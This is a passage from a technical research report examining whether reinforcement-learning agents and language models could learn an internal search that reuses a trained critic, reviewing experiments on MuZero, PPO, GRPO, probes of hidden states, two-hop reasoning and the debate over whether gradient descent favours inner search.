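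But the accuracy of the world model matters. Hamrick and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar mazes in a small version of Pac-Man. Scores began to fall beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but held up until 3,125 with the real simulator. The successful experiments above all used exact simulators or rules, whereas an internal search would have to learn its own world model.

### How the policy protects the search

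Several of these studies ran the same critic inside different kinds of search, with sharply different results. In the MuZero study, Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action regardless of the policy's preferences. Sokoban has five actions, so after five search steps the program has scored every next state and picks the action with the highest value. Breadth-first search did far worse than following the policy alone, even with the real simulator.

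Since the simulator was perfect, the values must be at fault. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the values are often wrong for actions the policy rarely takes. Ordinary tree search avoided the damage because it used the policy's probabilities to guide its search, which kept it near familiar states. MuZero may be especially prone to this problem because search chose its moves during training and would have kept it away from bad actions.

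Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on a PPO critic. Their program took the policy's most likely tokens, scored each resulting text with the critic, and sampled a token according to those scores, regardless of the policy's ranking. On positive sentiment, this succeeded 62.5% of the time, better than PPO alone but far below the tree search, and the text was less fluent. In the chatbot task, it lowered the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89, although combining the critic with the policy had slightly improved the chatbot.

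For the robot arm, Mishani and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps a limited number of the best-scoring options at each step and discards the rest. It used the same critic as PACHS and the actor's proposals, but it could not return to discarded options, so ranking errors that PACHS could recover from made it fail. It solved 39% of the shelf problems, while parallel attempts without a critic solved 54%.

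The one-step search in the opening section would keep some of this protection. It adds the evaluator's weighted score, w·u(a), to the direct reaction, h(a), which still rules out most bad actions while w is small. Training could therefore start using a critic whose rankings would be dangerous on their own, but the danger would grow as w increased.

A policy can also restrict a search too much. Liu and colleagues flattened the policy's probabilities so that their search spread more evenly across the tokens the policy suggested. With 10 simulations per token, this raised success on positive sentiment from 62.6% to 79.0%. Using 50 simulations and considering more tokens at each point raised it only to 86.7%. This fits the concern from AlphaGo that a policy trained by reinforcement learning may propose too few alternatives. Ten simulations per token were enough for most of the gain, which is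 encouraging for a search that has to fit inside a network, but each simulation ran a full language model and a full critic.

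## Whether the actor can reach the critic's computation

The search programs in these experiments could run the critic whenever they needed a score, because people had written code to call it. A search learned inside the actor can use only what the actor computes. Whether that includes anything from the critic depends mainly on how the designers arrange the two parts.

### Where the value loss goes

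| Arrangement | What the value loss trains | What the actor can read when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk with two heads | The trunk and the value head | The trunk's features, but not the value head's output |
| Separate networks | The critic only | Nothing from the critic |
| No critic | Nothing, since there is no value loss | Nothing, since there is no critic |

A shared trunk turns the observation into a list of numbers x, the *features*. In the simplest design, the actor's head gives action a the score mₐ·x, and the value head outputs V = k·x + b. If the target is y, the gradient of the squared error (V − y)² with respect to the features is 2(V − y)·k. Backpropagation passes this gradient to the trunk, so the value loss changes layers that the actor depends on. But each head computes its output from the features separately, so the actor's head does not receive V as an input when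 it scores actions.

That missing connection costs little when the value head is this simple. The trunk has already done the difficult computation, and the actor's head could reproduce V with one more weighted sum. The bigger problem is that V describes only the current state. Adding it to every action's score changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels:

e^(score(a) + V) / Σ e^(score(b) + V) = e^score(a) / Σ e^score(b)

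The actor could add different multiples of V to the scores of different actions, and so learn to take more risks when it is losing. It still couldn't compare the states that those actions lead to.

To use the critic's computation in search, the network has to evaluate imagined states. Suppose a 12-layer network needs its first ten layers to turn a board into features that predict value, and it has worked out an imagined board by layer 6. It can't send that board back to layer 1, so it would need a second value circuit in its remaining layers. A recurrent network like the Sokoban agent avoids this problem because it reuses the same layers. So does a language model that writes out a possible next step, since the new text passes through every layer.

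When the actor and critic are separate networks, the value loss does not update the actor's weights. In language models, however, the critic may start as a copy of the actor. The actor then keeps the features the critic started from, but does not gain what the critic learned afterwards.

### What sharing does to the features

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, describe the trade-off that designers face. A shared trunk lets features learned for one task help with the other, but the two losses can interfere. Their method, PPG, uses separate policy and value networks and gives the policy network a value head of its own. Training alternates between two phases:

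1. In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy network, while the value network learns separately by regression.
2. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network's extra head learns to predict the same value targets, with a penalty for changing the policy's action probabilities.

The extra head serves only to improve the policy network's features. The separate value network still supplies the estimates for the advantages.

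Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. PPG learned from less experience than PPO in nearly every game. More training in the auxiliary phase helped, up to about six passes through the data. They think this was due more to better features than to more accurate advantages. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, probably because of interference. A single-network version did almost as well. It blocked the value gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase but not during the auxiliary phase.

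Learning to predict value therefore gave the actor useful features, at least in games with complex images. Cobbe and colleagues note that sharing features is often unnecessary when the input is simpler. But features can help both tasks without the actor evaluating anything. For example, an enemy's position is needed both to dodge the enemy and to predict whether the agent will survive.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured what the features contain using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The table shows how mutual information changed in PPO agents on Procgen when the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

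| What the features reveal | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are successive | −96% | +324% |

The second row fits poorly with the critic proposal. The separate actor was trained without a value loss, yet its features contained more information about future returns than those of a trunk trained to predict them. An actor may therefore learn much of the information an evaluator needs without a critic. Mutual information doesn't measure whether the actor uses this information, or how much computation it would take to extract a value from it.

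The last row matters for the world model because predicting next states requires features that carry information about the next moment, and the separate actor lost nearly all of that information. Garcin and colleagues illustrate why with an assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The best action depends only on the current part, so the actor's features need to distinguish just two states, "accept" and "reject", and neither predicts what comes next. The critic has to keep track of more, such as how many parts are left. An agent that gained from planning might well retain more information about what follows, so the 96% loss may not apply to it.

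Other results on sharing seem to conflict. Garcin and colleagues report that Raileanu and Fergus (2021) also found that separate networks learned faster and did better on new levels. In agents with a shared trunk, Raileanu and Fergus found that *worse* value predictions went with better performance on new levels, whereas PPG improved the actor by teaching it to predict value. (Garcin and colleagues cite PPG as evidence for separation, but its policy network still learns from a value loss.)

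The first row of the table suggests an explanation. A critic can reduce its error by recognizing individual training levels and memorizing how they turn out, which is no use to an actor on a new level. Garcin and colleagues prove that the actor's average loss of return on new levels is at most

√(2D²·I / n)

where n is the number of training levels, I is the information that the actor's features carry about which level it is in, and values lie between −D/2 and D/2. With values between −1 and 1, 200 levels and I = 1, the limit is 0.2. Designers who care about new levels therefore have a reason to keep the value loss away from the actor, or to control it carefully as PPG does.

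A separate critic still shapes the actor's behavior during training. Garcin and colleagues found that it tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's task easier, which affects the data the agent collects. Some methods for improving the critic's features made its predictions more accurate but could keep the actor from reaching the best policy.

### What language-model developers use

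PPO for language models typically uses a separate critic about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles the cost of training. GRPO uses the average over a group of responses instead, and the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in a correct response then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in an incorrect one gets about −0.58.

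Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, describe GRPO and its variants as widely adopted and cite the strong results of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the company that introduced GRPO. Some developers still train critics, as in the work on VAPO, and companies that keep their training methods private may do either. But published methods for language models usually use either a critic that the actor can't read or no critic at all. The shared trunk, which gives the proposal its best chance, is found mainly in agents for games and control.

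### Reading value from the actor's own hidden states

Even without a critic, a language model might represent how likely it is to succeed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests this with POISE, the method whose baseline comes from a separate response to the same prompt. POISE uses *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Its probe receives three kinds of input:

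- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt
- the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the model's reasoning
- the model's average uncertainty about the next token (its *entropy*), calculated over the whole response, the reasoning and the answer

For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, the input is 5,123 numbers from layer 19 and the entropy calculation. A linear regression uses them to predict the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

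The researchers compared the probe with a critic initialized from the same model and checked both against the success rate over eight responses to each new prompt. The table gives the correlations on one set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Separate critic | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.723 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.441 | 0.784 |
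| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.495 | 0.661 |

They tested each model on five datasets, which also covered programming, tool use and following instructions. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 comparisons and the lower average error in 16.

The comparison favors the probe, though, because the critic saw only the prompt, while the probe also saw an attempt at the answer. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, a probe restricted to the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.569, below the critic's 0.676, although the two tests differed slightly, so this gap is approximate. The reasoning states alone reached 0.821, and entropy alone reached 0.780. The critic also had just 4,096 training examples, which is very few for a network with billions of weights. On programming problems, Qwen3-4B's critic had a correlation of 0.056, so it had learned almost nothing.

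A search inside the network would need value information before the last layers. Probes using hidden states from Qwen3-4B reached a correlation of 0.807 at layer 1 and 0.834 at layer 19. However, the probes also received entropy figures from the model's final output, which reach 0.780 by themselves. The early hidden states may have added very little, so the layer 1 result is not clear evidence that value is available early.

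POISE worked well as a training method. It raised Qwen3-4B's average score on a mathematics task from 25.8% to 50.1%. PPO with a full-sized critic that scored every token raised it to 49.3%. The next table shows averages over 17 benchmarks after training on six kinds of problem. RLOO uses the actual reward of one other response as its baseline, so it needs no prediction.

| Model | RLOO | DAPO | PPO with critic | POISE |
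|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.42 | 56.75 | 57.24 | 58.10 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 48.32 | 47.96 | 49.33 | 49.92 |

POISE beat PPO by less than a point in each case, so it is safer to conclude that the probe matched the critic than that it beat it. RLOO came within two points of POISE with a much cruder baseline. But the score on the mathematics task fell from 50.1% to 40.7% when each response's baseline came from its own hidden states, which breaks the independence that the baseline proof requires.

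None of this tests whether the probe can rank solutions to the same problem. The probe's target is the expected reward for the *prompt*, so a good solution and a bad one have the same target apart from sampling noise. Training therefore teaches the probe to ignore the differences that a search would need to detect. The paper leaves value estimates for individual tokens to future work.

The results weaken the case that a critic is needed to give the actor access to value information. The two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned by imitating a larger model's answers, with no value loss, and their hidden states still predicted success. If a learned search used this information, it would have a kind of ready-made evaluator, but not one that came from a critic.

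Two other approaches track value within a response, which makes them closer than POISE to what a search needs. Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate a state's value by averaging the returns of the states with the most similar hidden states. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* describes work by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), who identified a small set of "value neurons" whose activity predicts the value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons" that track temporal-difference errors. But a neuron that predicts value may have no effect on what the model writes.

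### How training can work without a critic

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it is surprising that models learn which steps matter. Two papers from 2026 propose explanations. If either is right, developers of language models have less reason to train a critic at all. (This may not carry over to other kinds of agent. One of the papers cites work by de Oliveira and colleagues, from 2025, which suggests that group averages generally can't replace a critic in classical reinforcement-learning environments.)

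Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that the calculation of the actor's gradient already carries information about value. They start with an idealized system in which each action is a smooth function of the state plus random noise, and each next state is a smooth function of the last state and action. Let R_t be the return from time t. The sensitivity of that return to the current state, λ_t = ∂R_t/∂s_t, follows the rule

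λ_t = (effect of s_t on the immediate reward) + γ·(effect of s_t on s_{t+1})ᵀ·λ_{t+1}

Backpropagation computes λ_t from the end of the episode to the beginning. Averaged over the noise, λ_t equals ∂V/∂s_t, the slope of the value function. In this idealized system, backpropagation therefore estimates how value changes with the state, although no critic has estimated the value itself.

Language models choose discrete tokens, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. Asadulaev and colleagues reply that it can go around, because attention lets later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones directly. They bound the part that goes missing at each token by

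C·√(H / log N)

where H is the entropy of the choice, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is a constant. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the square root is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.24 when it is torn between two equally likely tokens. The approximation is therefore worst when the model faces a real choice, which is also when a search would be most useful. The errors can build up over a long response too.

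The comparison with GRPO has another weakness. If the reward comes only at the end, the effect on the immediate reward is zero for every earlier token. GRPO's version of the rule replaces this effect with the advantage times the slope of the token's log-probability, which is usually not zero. Having the same form therefore doesn't guarantee that the two rules give the same results.

Asadulaev and colleagues tested the idea on 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability the model gave to the correct label. A score based on their theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. They acknowledge that this setup is partly a toy. Since the answer is a single token, the task doesn't test whether credit travels back through a long chain of reasoning.

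Even if the hypothesis holds for realistic tasks, it doesn't supply an evaluator. The slope exists only while training computes the gradient, so the model can't use it when choosing a token. A slope also describes the effect of small changes to a state, but a search has to compare states that may be quite different.

Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how tokens in the same training batch affect one another. They measured each token's probability before and after a GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, so many tokens in correct responses became less likely and many in incorrect responses became more likely. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of token j is approximately proportional to

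Aⱼ·‖gⱼ‖² + Σ Aₖ·(gⱼ·gₖ), summed over all other tokens k

where gⱼ is the gradient of token j's log-probability. The sum is the effect of the other tokens. Using only the model's last layer as an approximation, Cheng and colleagues show that two occurrences of the same token affect each other in proportion to (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ), where pⱼ and pₖ are the probabilities the model gave them. That factor is 0.01 if both probabilities are 0.9, and 0.49 if both are 0.3. Different tokens usually have little effect on each other.

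Suppose a model writes two correct solutions, each with an advantage of +1, and two incorrect ones, each with an advantage of −1. All four contain the phrase "let x be", so the updates to that phrase roughly cancel. Only the correct solutions contain a particular substitution, so its updates add up to +2. The model learns to favor the substitution even though GRPO never scored it separately. Cheng and colleagues call this the *cancellation hypothesis*.

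They have some good evidence for it. For a sample of tokens, they had the model finish the solution many times from just before and just after each one. The tokens that GRPO made more likely raised the chance of success more than those it made less likely, in both correct and incorrect solutions. The difference was small, reported in thousandths, but it grew with larger batches and more responses per prompt. When they put correct and incorrect solutions in separate updates, which prevents cancellation, performance fell substantially.

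They also changed GRPO to keep all responses to a prompt in the same update and balance correct responses with incorrect ones. This raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 37.8% to 45.0%, although ordinary GRPO had collapsed during that model's training. The gain for a four-billion-parameter model was smaller, from 49.1% to 50.8%. All these tests used mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong. The formula describes one small update, not a whole training run.

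Cancellation can identify useful steps without estimating the value of any state. It compares finished responses across a batch, and only the changed weights remain after the update.

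## How training could connect a search process to the critic

An actor that shares layers with a critic could use the critic's computation to compare actions. Gradient descent will build that connection only if each step toward it immediately improves performance. The actor might begin by using the value of the current state. The network would then have to represent the states that different actions lead to, apply the critic's computation to them, and let the resulting values affect its choice.

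### Uses for the value of the current state

The current state's value, V(s), is not enough to choose between actions, but as the previous section noted, it can affect how much risk the agent takes. Suppose a player who is behind wins 10% of the time with a safe move and 30% with a gamble, while a player who is ahead wins 95% of the time with the safe move and 70% with the gamble. Training can teach the agent to subtract a multiple of V(s) from the gamble's score, which makes the gamble less likely as the position improves. This raises the win rate immediately and needs no world model.

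Value estimates could also help a network decide how long to compute before acting. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) describes such a network, trained with PPO. It refines its representation of the current state up to eight times. After each refinement, three small heads output action probabilities, a value estimate and the probability of stopping. Training penalizes extra refinements. The agent averaged 3.3 refinements across twelve tasks. It scored higher than the best network with a fixed number of refinements on seven tasks and lower on four.

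The stopping head takes as input features trained partly by the value loss, but not the value estimate itself. Learning to predict value accounted for most of the improvement on one robot task, while the ability to stop early accounted for most of it on two others.

Salla and Stepputtis also compare their method with POGP, which uses value predictions to stop the computation once the predicted gains become small. The two methods earned similar returns on four simulated robots, but their method, which ignores the value estimate, used about 1.5 fewer steps per action. People wrote POGP's stopping rule, so neither system shows that training alone will connect a decision to a value estimate.

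Language models offer similar evidence. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the "value neurons" described earlier can also predict a model's confidence before it writes an answer. A model could use this prediction to decide whether to check its work, but in the paper's applications, researchers read the neurons from outside the model.

These uses would give the actor some connection to a value circuit before any search exists. They might also favor computing value early, because the actor has to decide before the last step whether to keep thinking. But they require only the value of the observed state, so they don't make the circuit work on imagined states.

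### When training strengthens the connection

The value circuit can start to help with choosing actions once the network predicts their results. In the opening section's one-step search, action a has the score h(a) + w·u(a), where h(a) is a direct reaction and w is the strength of the connection to the search. Let ŝ_a be the predicted next state after action a, and let V̂ be the critic's estimate. With V̂(ŝ_a) as the evaluator's score u(a), the push on w from state s is

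Cov(V̂(ŝ_a), Q(s,a))

The calculations that follow from this are original to this report. The covariance is over the actions the policy chooses, which at w = 0 come entirely from direct habits. Training starts to strengthen the connection if the covariance is positive on average over the states the agent visits.

For two actions, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in the critic's scores, V̂, times the difference in the true action values, Q, where p is the probability that the policy picks the better action. Suppose the critic scores the two predicted states 0.7 and 0.4, and the true values of the actions are 0.8 and 0.5. If the policy picks each action half the time, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0225. Once the policy picks the better action 95% of the time, the covariance falls to 0.0475 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.0043.

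Direct habits therefore compete with recruitment, because search can add little when they already produce the right choice. The covariance is also 0.0043 when the policy picks the worse action 95% of the time, so training is slow to strengthen the connection even where the connection would help most.

A critic that becomes accurate only after the policy has settled will therefore produce only a weak push toward using it in search. In Pan and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, the critic was worse than a constant guess for roughly the first 150 training steps, while the actor was already learning.

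### How direct habits compare with search

Direct habits also improve faster in any single state. With the evenly split policy and a step size of 1, one update raises h for the better action by 0.075 and lowers it for the other by 0.075, which widens the gap between their scores by 0.15. The update increases w by 0.0225. Because the critic's scores differ by 0.3, this widens the gap by only 0.00675, about 1/22 as much.

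However, w affects every state, while a stored habit affects only its own. Suppose the agent visits N such states equally often and stores a separate habit for each. On average, an update then widens each state's gap by 0.15/N through its habit, but still by 0.00675 through w. The search route is therefore faster when there are more than 22 states.

The number 22 is only illustrative. Real habits generalize to similar states, which helps them compete. Doubling the scale of the critic's output would reduce the threshold to about 6 states. But the calculation suggests that recruitment is more likely when an agent faces many situations that need different actions and share few shortcuts.

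The critic doesn't have to rank states well for the process to start. The critic in an earlier example correctly ordered siblings 0.02 apart only 56% of the time. With an evenly split policy, it would still produce an average covariance of 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0001. Its errors would make the covariance vary between states with a standard deviation of about 0.0007, but this would average out over enough states. A critic that gives siblings identical scores produces no push, which is a more serious problem for the flattened critics found in language models.

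If the direct habits contain nothing useful, w can keep growing as long as the critic's scores help more often than they hurt. If the habits are good, w eventually becomes large enough for the critic's mistakes to override them, and training stops strengthening the connection, at least for the kinds of states in the training data.

### When the critic supplies the target

The calculation so far uses the true value of each action. Real training uses an estimate, which comes partly from the critic if the program bootstraps. Suppose λ = 0, γ = 1 and there is no immediate reward. The estimate of Q(s,a) is then the critic's score for the next state. If the world model predicts that state correctly, the covariance becomes

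Cov(V̂(ŝ_a), V̂(ŝ_a)) = Var(V̂(ŝ_a))

A variance is never negative, so training strengthens the connection whenever the critic scores the actions differently, even if it ranks them in the wrong order.

For example, suppose the critic swaps the two scores above, giving 0.4 to the state reached by the better action and 0.7 to the other. The true covariance is −0.0225, so training on full returns (λ = 1) would weaken the connection. With λ = 0, the estimated covariance is +0.0225, so training would strengthen it. This mistake may correct itself later, because the agent takes the overrated action more often and the critic learns from the results. With λ = 0.95, the estimate for the next state has only 5% of the weight, and most of the signal comes from later rewards and estimates.

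Bootstrapping also makes it harder to tell from behavior whether a search process uses the critic. Training reinforces actions that lead to states the critic rates highly, so an actor with no search can learn habits that agree with the critic. Researchers would have to change the critic's output while the agent is acting to find out whether the agent's choices depend on it.

### What trains the world model

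Partial predictions can earn a partial reward. If the predicted states preserve only a tenth of the difference in value between siblings, the covariance is a tenth as large. But this does not mean that the policy gradient will make the predictions more accurate. Once w is above zero, the gradient with respect to the predicted state is

w·π(a|s)·(Q(s,a) − V(s))·∇V̂(ŝ_a)

where ∇V̂ is the direction in which the critic's score rises fastest. The update moves the prediction for a good action toward states that the critic scores highly, and the prediction for a bad action toward states it scores poorly. It never compares the prediction with the state that follows.

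The network could therefore learn to produce a high-scoring "prediction" after any action that has worked well before. That would be a direct habit, even though it passes through the value circuit. A useful world model probably needs another source of training, such as a loss for predicting the next state. Language models get something similar from pretraining. In game-playing agents, the critic may help indirectly, since Garcin and colleagues found that training a shared trunk for both the actor and the critic preserved information about successive observations that a separate actor lost.

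### Getting an imagined state to the value circuit

Even if the network makes good predictions, it still has to pass them to the value circuit. An imagined state forms in later layers, and it may be in a different format from the observations the circuit learned to process. The table lists the routes from the previous section and the main difficulty with each.

| Network | How it could score an imagined state | Main difficulty |
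|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | A second value circuit in later layers | Training has to build the second circuit |
| Recurrent | The same weights process the state on the next pass | The state may be in the wrong format |
| Language model that writes its reasoning | The model writes the state down and reads it back | The value may describe the whole response instead of the imagined state |

Research on two-hop questions offers indirect evidence about these difficulties. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The model must work out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the phrase doesn't name, and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. In this analogy, John Lennon is the imagined state, and recalling his spouse is applying the value circuit to it.

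Biran and colleagues tested six models with between 6.9 billion and 70 billion parameters. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what they represented. When a 40-layer model answered correctly, the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, typically appeared around layer 8 and the final answer around layer 17.

They also examined cases where a model could produce each fact separately but couldn't combine them. For these, they took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and ran the rest of the network again. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the position of the hidden state. The early layers could often retrieve a fact that the later layers could not. But a case counted as a success if any of the many pairs of layers worked, so a single fixed connection would probably correct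 fewer cases.

### Why later layers may need their own copy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data contained every fact by itself, and 95% of the facts could also appear in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from this 95%, but accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact had appeared only by itself.

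Zhang and colleagues explain that learning single facts doesn't train the upper layers to retrieve facts, because the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into an output. As evidence, they found that a linear formula could predict the final layer's activity from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. When they trained the upper layers to retrieve the missing facts from hidden states, performance improved substantially.

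A value circuit in a feedforward network may have the same problem, because learning to evaluate observed states would not train the later layers to evaluate imagined ones. Training could build a second circuit in those layers, but that would create a new evaluator rather than reuse the old one, so the critic would have contributed little.

Zhang and colleagues also tried making the network partly recurrent by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so each hidden state passed through the same computation twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact had been missing from two-hop training, and to 84% when both had. With real facts from Wikidata, it was 79% and 66%. The intermediate answer's representation also became much more like an ordinary input, with its cosine similarity to the corresponding input representation rising from about 0 to 0.81 (1 means the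 two point in the same direction).

### Why reusing the weights may not be enough

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop* that a recurrent network can still fail because of the format. They tested a transformer that ran all its layers twice, using 1,000 invented entities, half of which never appeared in two-hop training questions. It correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the entities that had appeared in those training questions, but only 8.3% of questions about the others.

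The first pass worked in both groups. After it, Fu and colleagues could decode the correct intermediate entity with a probability of almost 1. But the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the vector that normally represents that entity at the input. When they replaced about half of the hidden state with that input vector, accuracy approached 100% in both groups without further training.

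This matters when researchers look for search inside a network, because a probe might decode an imagined state perfectly even if the value circuit could not use it.

Fu and colleagues built this correction into a new architecture, also called DiscoLoop, which learned their two-hop tasks almost perfectly. But the result depends on the training objective. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as ordinary language models do, instead of only the answer. Trained this way, standard transformers, looped transformers and DiscoLoop answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate entity had not appeared in two-hop training. Zhang and Chen's own architecture, which also passes the intermediate entity along as an input vector, improved at first and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

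An agent trained only by reinforcement learning has no loss for predicting its observations, so it may be closer to the setting where these methods worked. Size alone did not quickly solve the problem for language models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters showed only the first signs of two-hop reasoning after training on a trillion tokens, even though the questions were about birth years and the relevant information took up just seven sentences.

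These experiments may exaggerate the difficulty for value circuits, because a value estimate, unlike the answer to a factual question, can be partly right. If a badly formatted imagined state still receives a score that correlates weakly with its true value, the covariance is positive and training can gradually improve the format. A recurrent agent such as the Sokoban player also trains on many levels, which gives it more chances to learn a common format than a model gets from a fact it sees only in isolation.

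### Written reasoning and the value of a whole response

Writing down a possible next step avoids the format problem, but the value circuit may then estimate a different quantity from the one the search needs.

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time. In one attempt it writes a bad substitution, which has a value of 0 if followed to the end, but 90% of the time the model backtracks and again has an 80% chance of success. The critic predicts the outcome of the whole response, including any backtracking, so the value after the substitution is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A search that used the critic to compare substitutions would therefore register a drop of only 0.08 for the bad one.

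The better a model is at recovering from errors, the less an error lowers the critic's value estimate, which makes the critic less useful for detecting errors. Training might still teach the model to backtrack after small drops in value, but the critic would have to be sensitive to changes within a response, and ordinary language-model critics often aren't.

Written reasoning gives many language models a good route for imagined states, but their critics, if they have any, are usually separate networks that the actor can't access. Any value circuit the actor uses would therefore probably have to come from pretraining or from learning to act.

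### Whether later training reuses earlier features

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that later training can put an existing feature to a new use. It studies backtracking, where a model abandons one approach and tries another, by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by further training.

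They used GPT-4o to find places where the reasoning model backtracked, then ran the same text through the original model. They took the original model's average internal activity shortly before these places and subtracted its average activity elsewhere. This gave them a direction, which is a particular pattern of change across many neurons. The most useful activity came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began.

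Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activity made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding it to the original model's activity did not. Directions calculated from the two models were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Ward and colleagues conclude that the original model already represented something that the further training connected to backtracking.

This supports the idea of recruitment, but it isn't evidence that the model recruited a *value* circuit. The researchers don't know what the direction represents. It was often active when the model did not backtrack and sometimes inactive when the model did, so they think it is only one part of the mechanism. Random noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat, though less than the direction did. They studied one reasoning model, which was trained on a larger model's answers, not with a critic. Comparing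 the direction with a probe for expected success would show whether value is involved.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) emphasizes change over reuse. It models reasoning as a series of transitions between internal states. Across models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the versions trained to reason had more distinct transition patterns than the originals, and transplanting their dynamics into the originals improved performance on difficult problems. The paper interprets these results as a global reorganization. Some features could still be reused, but researchers can't assume that an old value circuit would remain unchanged after later training.

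### Does gradient descent favor search?

Even if training could connect the parts of a search, a policy that doesn't search might perform better. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favor simple policies, and that a search with an objective can specify complicated behavior compactly. Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, arguing that a short program can be very slow. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order.

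A neural network has a fixed amount of computation, which Vendrov illustrates with a budget of 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A shorter program doesn't get more of either. He suggests that networks are more likely to learn collections of heuristics, or forms of control that adjust an action without comparing many candidates. He makes an exception for environments such as randomized mazes, where direct reactions have few regularities to exploit. This exception fits the calculation above, in which the search route is faster when separate habits don't generalize.

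A ready-made evaluator addresses only part of Vendrov's objection. It makes search easier to learn, but when acting, the agent must still run the value circuit again for each state it imagines.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* that efficient search doesn't have to score a long list of complete plans. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour, then look for a store near wherever they will be. They start with an easier problem that ignores most of the constraints, then add the constraints back. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing which paths to explore first.

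Wentworth argues that these heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. A network that faces many different problems could therefore learn a general method once and reuse it. Search is also recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may involve finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, so a procedure that accepts either destination is useful. Thane Ruthenis added in a comment that agents often face problems they could not have memorized, which creates direct pressure for generality.

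Vendrov replied that these arguments had made him substantially more inclined to expect learned search, but he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, not to the transformers popular at the time. Transformers have since gained a form of recurrence through written reasoning, so this restriction now matters less.

He still rejected the argument from compactness. If training favored policies with short descriptions, he would expect that researchers could shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed a factor of about 2 before performance dropped sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a factor of 2 could already reflect a strong preference for simplicity.

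The critic fits poorly into Wentworth's account. A search for a route to Sacramento must score places by how well they lead there, whereas a critic trained on the whole journey estimates the return from reaching Seattle. The critic could help choose between plans for the whole task, but the subproblems would need their own evaluators. If a network learned an evaluator that could take any goal as input, the critic might add little.

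### Actors and graders

Shard theory, a collection of claims about how humans and trained agents acquire values, offers another reason for doubt. According to the theory, reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations came before it, so the agent acquires drives and habits that suit particular situations and does not, by default, acquire an internal function that scores its plans.

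Some training methods create graders, and AlphaZero uses one to choose its moves. But when an agent contains a grader, it is generally because its designers put it there. In actor-critic training, designers also add a grader, but they don't use it to choose actions. The critic proposal requires training to connect the grader to the choice of action.

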